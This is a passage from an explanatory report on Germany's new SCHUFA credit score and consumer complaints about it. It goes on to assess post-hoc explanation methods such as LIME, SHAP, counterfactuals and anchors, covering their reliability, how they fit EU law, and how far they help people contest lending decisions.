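A case entered the report only if someone was unhappy enough to seek advice and an adviser found the story remarkable. The 9% of people who moved up a band had little reason to visit an advice centre. The cases can show what kinds of problem occur, although mostly from the consumer's side alone, but vzbv acknowledges that they cannot show how common a problem is, either among people who seek advice or in the population.

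Many people complained that their rating had dropped although their finances hadn't changed. One said that the new system lowered his rating sharply a day after the old one had raised it. Another had more than €300,000 in available cash and no debts but got 695 points, which is only an acceptable score.

Others could not find out why their rating had changed. A consumer in Saxony wrote the day after the launch that he could not tell which factors were responsible or how to improve his score, although SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent one. Some of these people may not have used the explanation tool in SCHUFA's free online account, and vzbv does not report how many had. But the tool could not have fully explained a fall from outstanding to acceptable. It shows the points that make up a new total of 700, for example, but the change also depends on the old score,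 and SCHUFA never published the weights behind that.

A third group had trouble with SCHUFA itself. One person wrote in early April to request information and a correction, and had heard nothing by 3 May. Another disputed SCHUFA's record of how long he had lived at his address, a criterion worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official registration certificate and supplied it, and he reported that SCHUFA did not tell him where its information came from. Knowing the formula helped him see that how long he had lived there mattered, but he still needed someone at SCHUFA to correct the record.

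### Knowing the points and accepting the criteria

Several of the complaints came from people who understood the score quite well. A consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Others objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank, or to getting few points because they had never wanted a credit card. The old scores may have penalised the same things, but people could hardly object to weights they could not see, so a rise in complaints of this kind is partly a result of the transparency.

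More information would not resolve them. The man with €300,000 can find out exactly where he lost 304 of the 999 points. None of the twelve criteria concerns savings or income, so he got no points for his money. He would understand his score perfectly and probably still consider it wrong. vzbv also separates the two issues, asking first how consumers can learn how a score affects their chances of getting a loan, and second how to stop companies from penalising people for things unrelated to paying bills.

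SCHUFA defends its criteria on statistical grounds, saying that people who have recently moved run into payment difficulties more often and that people with mortgages default less, in part because a bank has already checked them thoroughly. These claims are plausible, but SCHUFA's pages on the criteria give no default rates, so readers can't check how large the effects are. Even accurate rates would describe movers only as a group. Someone who moves for a better job gets the same zero points as someone who moves because she can't pay the rent, and statistics alone can't settle whether a credit bureau should treat them alike.

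Age is the most contentious issue. The consumer's age is not one of the twelve criteria, although Huertas lists it as one. The mistake is understandable because two of the criteria put young adults at a disadvantage. A bank contract earns the full 69 points only if it is at least 20 years old, and a credit card earns the full 81 only after 15 years. Since banks generally lend only to adults, hardly anyone can earn the maximum for a card before 33 or for a bank contract before 38. A 22-year-old in Saxony complained that SCHUFA was treating the normal circumstances of his age as risks.

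Young people can also lose points by starting to build a credit history. Someone with no credit card gets 24 points, while a first card earns nothing for six months. If there is also one inquiry, which takes away 35 points, the score is 24 + 35 = 59 points lower at the start. After a year the inquiry no longer counts and the card earns 23 points, so the score is still one point lower than it would be without the card. By the fifth year the card earns 59 points, and the score is 35 points higher than it would be without it.

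SCHUFA replies that the new score improves faster than the old ones when people pay reliably, which should help younger consumers. The consumer advice centre quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* thinks the young are only partly right to feel disadvantaged. According to the same article, regional banks also consider other factors when they assess a customer.

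SCHUFA has a stronger answer to the complaint about shopping around. It says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. Readers can check the second figure, since the two inquiry criteria are worth 216 of the 999 points, or 22%. SCHUFA also counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing credit card offers over a weekend lowers a score no more than applying for one card. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for people who lose points by switching contracts.

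With the published table, people can see how to raise their scores much more precisely than they could with a black-box score. But the table also encourages some choices that are bad for them, such as staying with an expensive bank or keeping an old credit card to protect a score. Some of the people in vzbv's report felt that they had to plan their contracts around the points.

### The scores that consumers cannot see

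On 30 September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score that uses different criteria and weights. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) summarises their findings. SCHUFA plans more special scores, and business customers can already buy extra information from a pool of up to 40 features, such as how many loans a person has and how much they owe on loans and leases.

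IT Finanzmagazin, a trade magazine that had praised the reform, complains that SCHUFA promised complete transparency while selling companies tools that this transparency did not cover. The magazine does not object to special scores as such, since a bank that assessed a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan would be doing its job badly. SCHUFA rejected the charge of opacity, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

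The extra products also suggest that the twelve criteria leave out useful information about risk, since lenders would otherwise have little reason to pay for more features. But a lender may also want to know about existing debts to check that a customer can afford the loan. The readable score could turn out to be accurate enough for phone contracts but too crude for mortgages, in which case consumers would get clearer reasons for minor decisions than for major ones.

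New German rules on scoring may apply to some of these products. Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*. In June, vzbv had asked whether the rules would reliably cover every credit score that companies buy from outside providers, and the mortgage score is an obvious test case.

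## How are black-box models explained from outside, and how reliable are the results?

A lender that keeps using a black-box model can explain each decision with a second program, which doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. The program changes the applicant's features, records what happens to the score, and summarises the results. These post-hoc explanations help developers find faults, but they are weak evidence of why a lender refused a particular person. Different methods often rank the same person's features differently, and some give a different result each time they run. Even a perfectly calculated explanation of one person's score may reveal nothing about how a complex model scores anyone else.

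The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and anchors. They all explain models that score or classify people. A language model can also write reasons for its own answers, but that is a different technique with its own problems.

### LIME

LIME, which Marco Túlio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the black box with a simple formula that only has to work for people similar to the applicant. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, describes the steps. The program

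1. creates many variations on the applicant by changing her features at random,
2. runs the black box on each variation,
3. gives more weight to the variations that are closest to her, and
4. fits a simple formula to the weighted results.

The numbers in the formula are the explanation. Patel used 5,000 variations for each person.

The invented lender's model has only eight possible profiles, so LIME can use all of them. Suppose it gives the applicant's own profile a weight of 1 and halves the weight for each feature that differs from hers. The formula that fits best is

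score ≈ 0.98 − 0.06 × (low income) − 0.19 × (missed payment) − 0.12 × (many recent applications),

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. The formula gives the applicant 0.61, close to her real score of 0.60. It gives a person with a clean record 0.98 instead of 0.94, because that profile is the furthest from hers and has the least weight.

Somebody has to choose how quickly the weights fall. If all eight profiles count equally, the figure for recent applications is −0.10. If almost all the weight is on profiles that differ from the applicant's in at most one feature, it approaches −0.16. The lender's model doesn't determine which figure is right.

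### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his values in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied them to machine learning in a method called SHAP. The features are the players, and they share the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score. The value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

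Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j. The term v(S) is the score of someone who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature j switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible switching orders in which the features in S, and no others, switch before j.

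Suppose the reference is a person with a clean record, who scores 0.94. With three features there are six orders:

| Order of switching | Low income | Missed payment | Many recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, payment, applications | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| income, applications, payment | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| payment, income, applications | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| payment, applications, income | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
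| applications, income, payment | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| applications, payment, income | −0.06 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.06** | **−0.18** | **−0.10** |

In the first row, the score falls from 0.94 to 0.88, 0.76 and then 0.60. The three averages add up to −0.34, the total change from 0.94 to 0.60.

When features interact, an applicant can't reliably add back her Shapley values to work out her new score, even though they look like the deductions in a points score. The deductions of 5, 18 and 10 points in the earlier example apply to everyone, and an applicant can add them back. If the applicant here adds back her Shapley values for income and recent applications, she gets 0.60 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.76 and concludes that she would still be below the threshold of 0.78. The model would actually give her 0.80, and the lender would approve the loan.

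The values also depend on the reference:

| Reference | Reference score | Low income | Missed payment | Many recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Missed payment only | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Average of all eight profiles | 0.795 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.065 |

The person in the second row has the lowest score that still gets a loan. Both that person and the applicant missed a payment, so the missed payment explains none of the difference between their scores. Each row correctly explains a different gap, such as the one between the applicant's 0.60 and 0.94, or between her 0.60 and 0.80. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a different reference group defines different Shapley values. An applicant who receives Shapley values without the reference can't tell which gap they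 explain.

The reference is usually a group of real customers, and the program fills in the missing features from their records. This can create people who do not exist. If SCHUFA's criteria were the features, the program might combine a 22-year-old's current address with a bank contract that another customer opened 20 years ago, and the explanation would depend partly on how the model scores this impossible person. Exact calculation also takes too long when there are many features, so programs usually test only a sample of the possible combinations.

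### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation, proposed counterfactual explanations with Chris Russell in 2017. A program looks for the smallest change to the applicant's features that would reverse the decision. Unlike LIME and Shapley values, a counterfactual explanation takes account of the decision threshold.

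For the invented applicant, having no missed payment would have been enough, and so would a higher income together with fewer recent applications. A higher income alone would have given her only 0.66, and fewer applications alone only 0.76.

Which counterfactual is "smallest" depends on how the program measures distance. If it counts changed features, the smallest is the one that removes the missed payment. If it measures how hard the changes would be to make, the other is smaller, because she can't undo a missed payment but might be able to earn more and stop applying for credit.

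In practice, programs often return a change that alters the decision without proving that it is the smallest such change. In *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), three search methods each found a successful counterfactual for the same German loan applicant, but the three were not identical.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is enough to produce the model's decision in all or most cases, whatever the person's other features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed the method in 2018. An anchor's coverage is the share of people to whom the rule applies, and its precision is the share of those people who get the same decision as the applicant whose case is being explained.

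If the eight profiles are equally common, the rule "missed payment" covers half of all people and has a precision of 75%, because the lender refuses three of the four profiles with a missed payment. The rules "missed payment and low income" and "missed payment and many recent applications" each cover only a quarter of people, but have a precision of 100%.

Anchors can show that features matter in combination, but a list of Shapley values cannot. However, the rule about recent applications would still prevent the applicant from getting the loan if her income were higher, and she might not realize this if she receives only the rule about low income.

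### Do different methods agree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it.

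The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets and eight models. One model was a neural network that predicted whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk. Although the network used only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of those features for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German loan data with 20 features.

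Part of this disagreement is to be expected, because some of the six methods measure how the score responds to a tiny change in a feature, while others measure how much the feature contributed in total. A borrower's income may have raised her score a lot even though one more euro would make no difference. The two methods that measure response agreed consistently with each other, and so did two of the methods that measure contribution. The strong disagreements among these four methods were between the two pairs.

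That offers little reassurance, because people who use explanations often don't know which question they are asking. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do, and loan applicants are unlikely to do better.

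Explanations also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied SHAP to different models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. In one example, both types rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions in one and age in the other.

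This shows that the choice among equally good models can affect the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. Even an applicant whom every accurate model would refuse can get a different list of reasons depending on which model the lender chose. The result does not show that SHAP is wrong, because the two models may reach the same answer in different ways.

### Does the same method give the same answer twice?

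Hwang and colleagues tested how much SHAP's results change when the model and the person being explained stay the same. They ran SHAP five times for each person, each time with a newly drawn reference group of 100 people. For a neural network trained on the "Give Me Some Credit" data, the feature ranked most important differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. But for the same type of network trained on two much smaller datasets, one on German loans and one on diabetes, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

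The amounts changed little, but the rankings changed because several features had nearly equal amounts, so a small shift could reverse their order. This matters for an American adverse action notice, which lists the principal reasons for a refusal but not how much each one counted. A lender could send two different notices about the same decision, each based on a proper run of the same program.

A lender can reduce the problem by drawing the reference group in a better way, which lowered the 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the group with a fixed summary of typical customers made the results much more repeatable, but they often differed from those calculated with the full data, so repeatability alone is not a good test. For tree-based models, a lender can also use TreeSHAP, a version that uses the structure of the trees and need not rely on sampling in the same way.

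The lender could also run the program several times and report only the reasons that keep appearing. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to produce one explanation for each of 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds per person, so a few extra runs for each person the lender refuses would take little time.

In Patel's test on 120 people from American census data, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. Patel also grouped people's ages into three, five or ten bands before giving them to the model. In all six versions of the test, this changed the amount SHAP attributed to age by more than its usual variation between runs, although the ranking of features hardly changed and the model's yes/no prediction changed for at most 5.8% of people.

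Patel's rankings were much more stable than those of the network trained on credit data. The difference probably comes from both the model and the data, so a lender has to rerun explanations of its own model to find out how stable they are. An applicant can't rerun them, and anyone who issues an explanation can also shape it.

### When can an explanation tell people anything new?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that much of the trouble with these explanations comes from the complexity of the models, not from badly designed methods. They ask what a person could learn from a perfectly calculated explanation.

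Suppose the applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree. Her score of 0.60 rules out every tree that would have given her a different score, and her Shapley values rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it also narrows down how the model could treat other people.

To make this exact, they draw a random sample S of other people. F_predict is the set of all models that would give the applicant her score, and F_explain is the set of those for which her explanation would also be correct. The explanation is informative if

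Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

for large enough samples. The expression F|S means all the combinations of scores that models in F could give to the people in S, and ⊊ means that the first collection is missing something that the second contains. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes at least one way of scoring the sample. If it never does, for samples of any size, the explanation is uninformative.

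The theorem is that Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep. The proof starts with any tree that gives the applicant a score of 0.60 and scores 1,000 other people in any way. Her Shapley values depend only on the tree's average score and on its scores for profiles that match her exactly in at least one feature, such as her income to the last cent. If the features are precise enough, none of the 1,000 people matches her in any of them. A very deep tree can also have leaves so narrow that they contain none of those people. Changing the scores in these leaves can produce the required average and the required Shapley values for the applicant without changing the scores of the 1,000 people.

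The applicant's explanation is therefore compatible with every possible treatment of those 1,000 people. She might conclude that the lender penalises missed payments in general, but the explanation would be equally correct if it penalised nobody else for them. The paper proves similar results for other methods, and shows which extra knowledge would help:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows |
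|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how the score responds to tiny changes, a close relative of LIME) | any smooth function | a limit on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes |
| Shapley values | a tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | a limit on the tree's depth, or the counterfactual's score and a limit on how fast scores can change |

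Two kinds of explanation are informative even for very complex models. An anchor without exceptions gives the model's decision for everyone it covers. A counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest shows that anyone who is closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. However, the usual search programs can't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the closest.

Receiving more explanations does not help if their number is finite. Knowing that the model is additive does not help either if its curves can be arbitrarily jagged. Shapley values then give the exact contribution of the applicant's income, but somebody who earns one cent more could be treated quite differently. A lender with an additive model therefore has a good reason to publish the whole curves.

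The theorem has less force for yes/no features. In the invented lender's model, the counterfactual about the missed payment reveals the decision for everyone with a low income, many recent applications and no missed payment. The proof requires features that vary continuously, and real credit files contain both types. The theorem also assumes that the recipient wants certainty. Someone who thinks lenders rarely use models with extremely jagged decision boundaries can still make a reasonable guess from an explanation. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to later research.

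The positive results also need some caution, because "informative" is a weak requirement. Shapley values count as informative if the applicant knows that the tree has at most 50 levels, but such a tree could have about a quadrillion leaves. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be informative without being useful.

A lender that wants people to rely on its explanations should also tell them how complicated its model can be. For example, it could state that €100 more or less in monthly income never changes the score by more than 0.02, and someone would have to check that. The theorem rules out explaining an unrestricted model one applicant at a time, but it doesn't show that lenders have to switch to interpretable models, because the restricted model could still be a neural network.

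### How well do the methods fit the law?

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They then worked out which properties each article of the AI Act requires. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must

- include only features that really influenced the output,
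- leave out none that did,
- stay much the same when the input changes slightly,
- resist manipulation, at least to some extent, and
- be short.

The overall score is the average of three parts: faithfulness (the first two properties), robustness (the next two, with manipulation counting half) and brevity. Applying their formula to their ratings gives these results for Article 86:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
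|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the articles on instructions for deployers and on technical documentation. The ranking stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues varied the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2.

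The ratings are less reliable. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised them based on the literature. They say the ratings are meaningful only for comparing methods, so SHAP's 0.80 does not prove that it complies with the Act. They gave SHAP a 4 for stability, which is hard to reconcile with its top reason changing in 42.9% of pairs of runs. If SHAP received a 1 for stability, like the other three methods in the table, its overall score would fall to 0.67, just behind anchors. SHAP's top rating for faithfulness also assumes exact Shapley values, which lenders often can't calculate.

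The assessment does not cover interpretable models used to make the decision directly, so it can help a company choose an explanation method but not decide whether to keep its black box. No explanation method can supply everything Article 86 requires. A rejected job applicant is entitled to know what role the software's ranking played in the decision, and only the employer knows whether anyone looked beyond the top 20.

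The GDPR may be harder to satisfy. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a company must describe the procedure it "actually applied". A LIME formula does not meet this requirement well, since the lender never used it to make decisions. Shapley values come from the real model, but they divide up its result without describing how the model reached it. The CJEU has cautiously approved truthful counterfactuals, although the later German judgment also requires SCHUFA to explain how it weighs different types of data.

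Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) described this mismatch in *Get Your Act Together*, which compared explainability research with the draft AI Act. Researchers mostly treated transparency as a property of an algorithm, while the law treated it as a means to other ends, such as accountability. Gyevnar and colleagues also pointed out that many explanation programs meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which raises the question of who should check them.

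*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanations from European law. In 2026, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber followed it with a systematic review of research on the EU right to explanation. Its title refers to a "law-XAI translation gap" (XAI stands for explainable AI).

This gap exists partly because the output looks strange to people outside the field. Górski cites research in which people who received LIME and SHAP explanations were unsure how to interpret them, and a study in which tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the ones they normally worked with. A company can add instructions for reading an explanation, but Górski warns that these may themselves introduce bias.

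### What explanations are still good for

Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that most of this criticism applies the wrong standard. Developers use the explanations to find faults, and a method that sometimes misleads can still find many. Günther and colleagues accept this use, and Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model.

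*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes a credit model that refused an applicant but would have accepted the same person for a slightly larger loan. A counterfactual search revealed this, and LIME also showed that a larger loan counted in the applicant's favour. A developer who sees such a result has good reason to suspect a fault and can look for it in other cases.

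Disagreement between explanation methods can still be useful to a developer. *XALIGN* (2026) displays the results of LIME and two versions of SHAP together, so that analysts can look more closely where they conflict. When all three agree, analysts can be somewhat more confident, but agreement between the two versions of SHAP means less than agreement with LIME because both versions calculate Shapley values.

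This defence is convincing for developers because they can test an explanation. If SHAP suggests that a model penalises people for moving house, they can change the address history in a thousand files and see whether the model's output changes. A refused applicant has only the explanation and no way to test it. *Lost in Translation*, a law article, distinguishes the value of reasons to decision-makers, whom they help to improve, from their value to the people affected, for whom they are a matter of due process and respect for human agency. Success in debugging is evidence that explanations help developers, but not that they help anyone challenge a decision.

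Defenders of counterfactual explanations have a better argument about recourse. A correct counterfactual gives an applicant who wants a loan next year one change that will work, and she does not need to understand the whole model to use it. But she will probably not match it exactly. If the lender tells her that an income of €2,400 a month would be enough and she comes back with €2,450, a sufficiently erratic model could refuse her again. The lender might also have replaced the model by then.

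The lender can solve both problems without explaining anything further. It can check that the model would approve her at any income above €2,400 if her other features stayed the same, and promise to honour that result for a year. She could rely on the promise even if she understood nothing about the model, but it would not tell her whether the first refusal was right.

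## Do explanations help people challenge a wrong decision?

An explanation can help a person challenge a wrong decision, but it is seldom enough to get the decision reversed. It can show a rejected loan applicant which entries in her file counted against her, but not whether they are true. In several recent experiments, explanations did not make people better at noticing a model's mistakes, and in a 2026 study of court rulings, they made people less inclined to appeal. A rejected applicant gets more help from seeing her data, testing the model with corrected data, and submitting evidence that the model ignored.

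### Recourse and contestation

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time, while contestation means arguing that the decision was wrong and that the organisation should reverse it. If the invented lender's applicant earns more and stops applying for credit, she can get the loan next year. That is recourse, and it assumes the lender was right to refuse her this year. But if the lender's records show a missed payment and she never missed one, she shouldn't have to change anything. The lender should correct its records and approve the loan now.

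People need different information to seek recourse than to contest a decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse depends on features a person can change, while a complaint of discrimination usually concerns features they can't, such as race or age. One counterfactual can therefore rarely serve both purposes. A lender also has more reason to help with recourse, since good advice may win it a customer, while revealing evidence of its own mistake may expose it to a legal claim.

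### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König compare the lender's decision with two standards of correctness:

- The **normatively correct** decision matches what will really happen. The lender approves the applicant if she would repay and refuses her if she would not.
- The **epistemically correct** decision matches what her true features x justify. The lender approves her if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with those features and τ is the lender's threshold.
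- The **actual** decision uses the model's estimate p̂ and the features x̃ in the lender's file. The lender approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

The actual decision can be epistemically wrong because the model's estimate is off or because the file is.

Suppose the applicant's score of 0.60 is accurate, and the lender refuses 100 people like her. All 100 refusals are epistemically correct because 0.60 is below the threshold of 0.78, but about 60 are normatively wrong because those people would have repaid. The lender can't tell which people would repay, and lending to all 100 would lose it about $18,000.

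Both standards hold the lender to its own aims and to the risk it has chosen to accept. The framework does not cover the complaint that a threshold of 0.78 is unfairly strict. This makes it narrower but more practical, because people settle most disputes by negotiation, and a lender is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own principles.

Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the claims that a refused person might make:

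| Claim, strongest first | What it means for the loan | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justified a loan | Errors in her data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or somebody similar | Counterfactuals or anchors that conflict with common sense |
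| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her or somebody similar | LIME results that conflict with common sense |

Only the top two are grounds for reversing her refusal. Nearly every model is wrong about somebody.

### What a strange explanation proves

An explanation can conflict with common sense without showing whether the decision being challenged is wrong, although people often hope it will. The credit model mentioned earlier, a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on German loan data, refused a loan request for 1,344 but would have accepted one for 1,382. Two such similar requests should surely get the same answer, so one of the decisions is wrong. But the counterfactual does not show which one, and perhaps the tree should have refused both requests.

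The proof uses a made-up model with one feature, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals the feature, and the threshold for a loan is an estimated chance of 50%. For low values, the model's estimate is twice the true chance. It gives a person with a value of 0.20 an estimate of 40% and correctly refuses her. A counterfactual tells her that she would have got the loan at 0.26, where the model estimates 52%. This reveals that the model wrongly approves people at 0.26, whose true chance is only 26%, but it doesn't reveal a mistake in her own refusal.

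A LIME explanation proves even less about whether a decision was wrong. When the feature is above 0.5, the same model's estimates fall as the feature rises, although the true chance goes up. LIME would show that the feature counts in the wrong direction. But a person at 0.60 gets an estimate of 80% instead of 60%, and approving her is correct at either figure.

The argument about anchors is less convincing. Suppose a rule of thumb correctly identifies some facts as sufficient for a loan, while an anchor shows that the model treats other facts as sufficient for a refusal. If some people fit both descriptions, the model must be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about the applicant. If the rule covers the applicant, however, her own refusal was wrong. The paper's counterexample avoids this case by using a person whom the rule does not cover. But an applicant whom the rule does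 cover could challenge her refusal as soon as she heard about it, using the rule without the anchor.

The German example also comes from an unusually bad model. The researchers let the decision tree grow without limit, and it was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. The example shows what a counterfactual can and cannot prove, but it is weak evidence of how often lenders' models behave like this.

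How much this matters depends on what the applicant is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The 1,382 result would not justify overturning the refusal, but it would be a good reason to review it. A counterfactual can also support a stronger challenge when the complaint is discrimination. If an employer's model would have offered a rejected applicant an interview had he been white, he can object to the use of race no matter how accurate the model is. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections like this one, so their theorems don't count against it.

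### A false entry in the file

Suppose the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake. The applicant's correct score is 0.82, above the threshold, so she should have got the loan. The lender may tell her that it would have approved her if her file had shown no missed payment. She then knows which entry was decisive, but the program that produced the explanation used the same file as the model and could not detect that the entry was false. She has to notice that herself. If the lender instead sends her the other counterfactual, about income and applications, she may never learn that her file contains a missed payment.

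Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its system records her debt-to-income ratio as too high. The figure might come from a clerical error, a wrong formula or old data. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error only if it mentioned this ratio and stated a limit that she already met. They argue that it would be much simpler for the bank to show applicants the data it has on file and ask them to confirm it.

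Finding an error is not always enough to reverse a decision. If the false entry were the applicant's recent credit applications, her correct score would be 0.76, and if it were her low income, the score would be 0.66. The lender would still refuse her either way. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. The applicant could enter her record without the missed payment and see her score change to 0.82.

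This is the strongest of their three kinds of evidence. If she proves that she paid on time, and the lender's own model approves people with her true features, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning the model. Proving that a record is wrong may still be hard, as it was for the man who disputed the address SCHUFA had recorded for him.

### Equally good models that disagree

The second kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity: some equally good models might have approved the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if her data are correct,

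P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{ P(d̂ = approve), P(d̂ = refuse) },

where d is the epistemically correct decision, d̂ is the decision of a model drawn at random from the equally good ones, and P is the share of those models. The proof is short. If the correct decision is to approve her, all the models that refuse her are wrong. If it is to refuse her, all the models that approve her are wrong. So if 70 models in 100 refuse her and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong about her.

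This does not mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusing her was correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her. The bound is also a poor measure of how strong a complaint is. If a lender happened to use the only model in 100 that refuses an applicant, she has a very strong complaint, but the bound is 1%. She would learn more from the share of models that would have approved her, which is 99%.

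This kind of evidence does not help the invented applicant. The lender's original model gives her 0.60, and the two points scores described earlier give her 61 and 66 points, so she would be refused under all three. It could help the person whose only problem is a missed payment, who gets 0.80 from the original model, 76 points from one points score and 80 from the other.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that lenders should accept disagreement between models as a reason to reverse a refusal, unless they have good reason to think their own model is better. Lenders may resist this, because only refused people would bring up the disagreement. If one favourable model were enough, the lender would approve everyone whom any decent model approves, which amounts to lowering its threshold. Suppose three equally good models put a person's chance of repayment at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The third would approve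 her, but if the average of 0.70 is right, the lender can expect to lose $80 on the loan.

A lender could more easily agree to reverse a refusal when the models' average is above the threshold. For the person with only a missed payment, the average is about 0.787, and the lender could expect to earn about $7. A lender allowed to choose the models could pick near copies of its own. The paper calls for selecting them at random, without looking at the person's features. It also acknowledges that lenders might object to the cost of training several models that all meet strict fairness standards.

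### Facts that the model ignored

A student accused of cheating can ask her professor to consider earlier drafts, but a model cannot use a fact for which it has no feature. The invented applicant might really have missed the payment, but have a letter from her bank admitting that its system failed that day. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a letter overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the decision.

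They support it with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence. They also support it with a theorem that, if the lender's estimates are as good as its information allows, more information never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions.

The proof works only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the invented lender approves a group of people who all have a 0.80 chance of repaying, so that 20% of its decisions are wrong. The lender then learns a fact that splits the group into two halves, with chances of 0.77 and 0.83. It now refuses the first half, of whom 77% would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 17% will default. The share of wrong decisions rises to 47%, but the lender's average profit per applicant rises from $20 to $25, because a default costs it much more than a lost customer. More information therefore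 still serves the lender's aims, but it may not reduce the number of people whom the lender wrongly refuses.

In practice, the lender has no estimate of how much a bank's letter should raise a score, so the applicant has to persuade a member of staff. Applicants will also submit only favourable evidence, and a sensible lender will allow for that. Some people won't realise that they have relevant evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. To challenge the prediction, he has to know how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

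### Does the GDPR already give access to this evidence?

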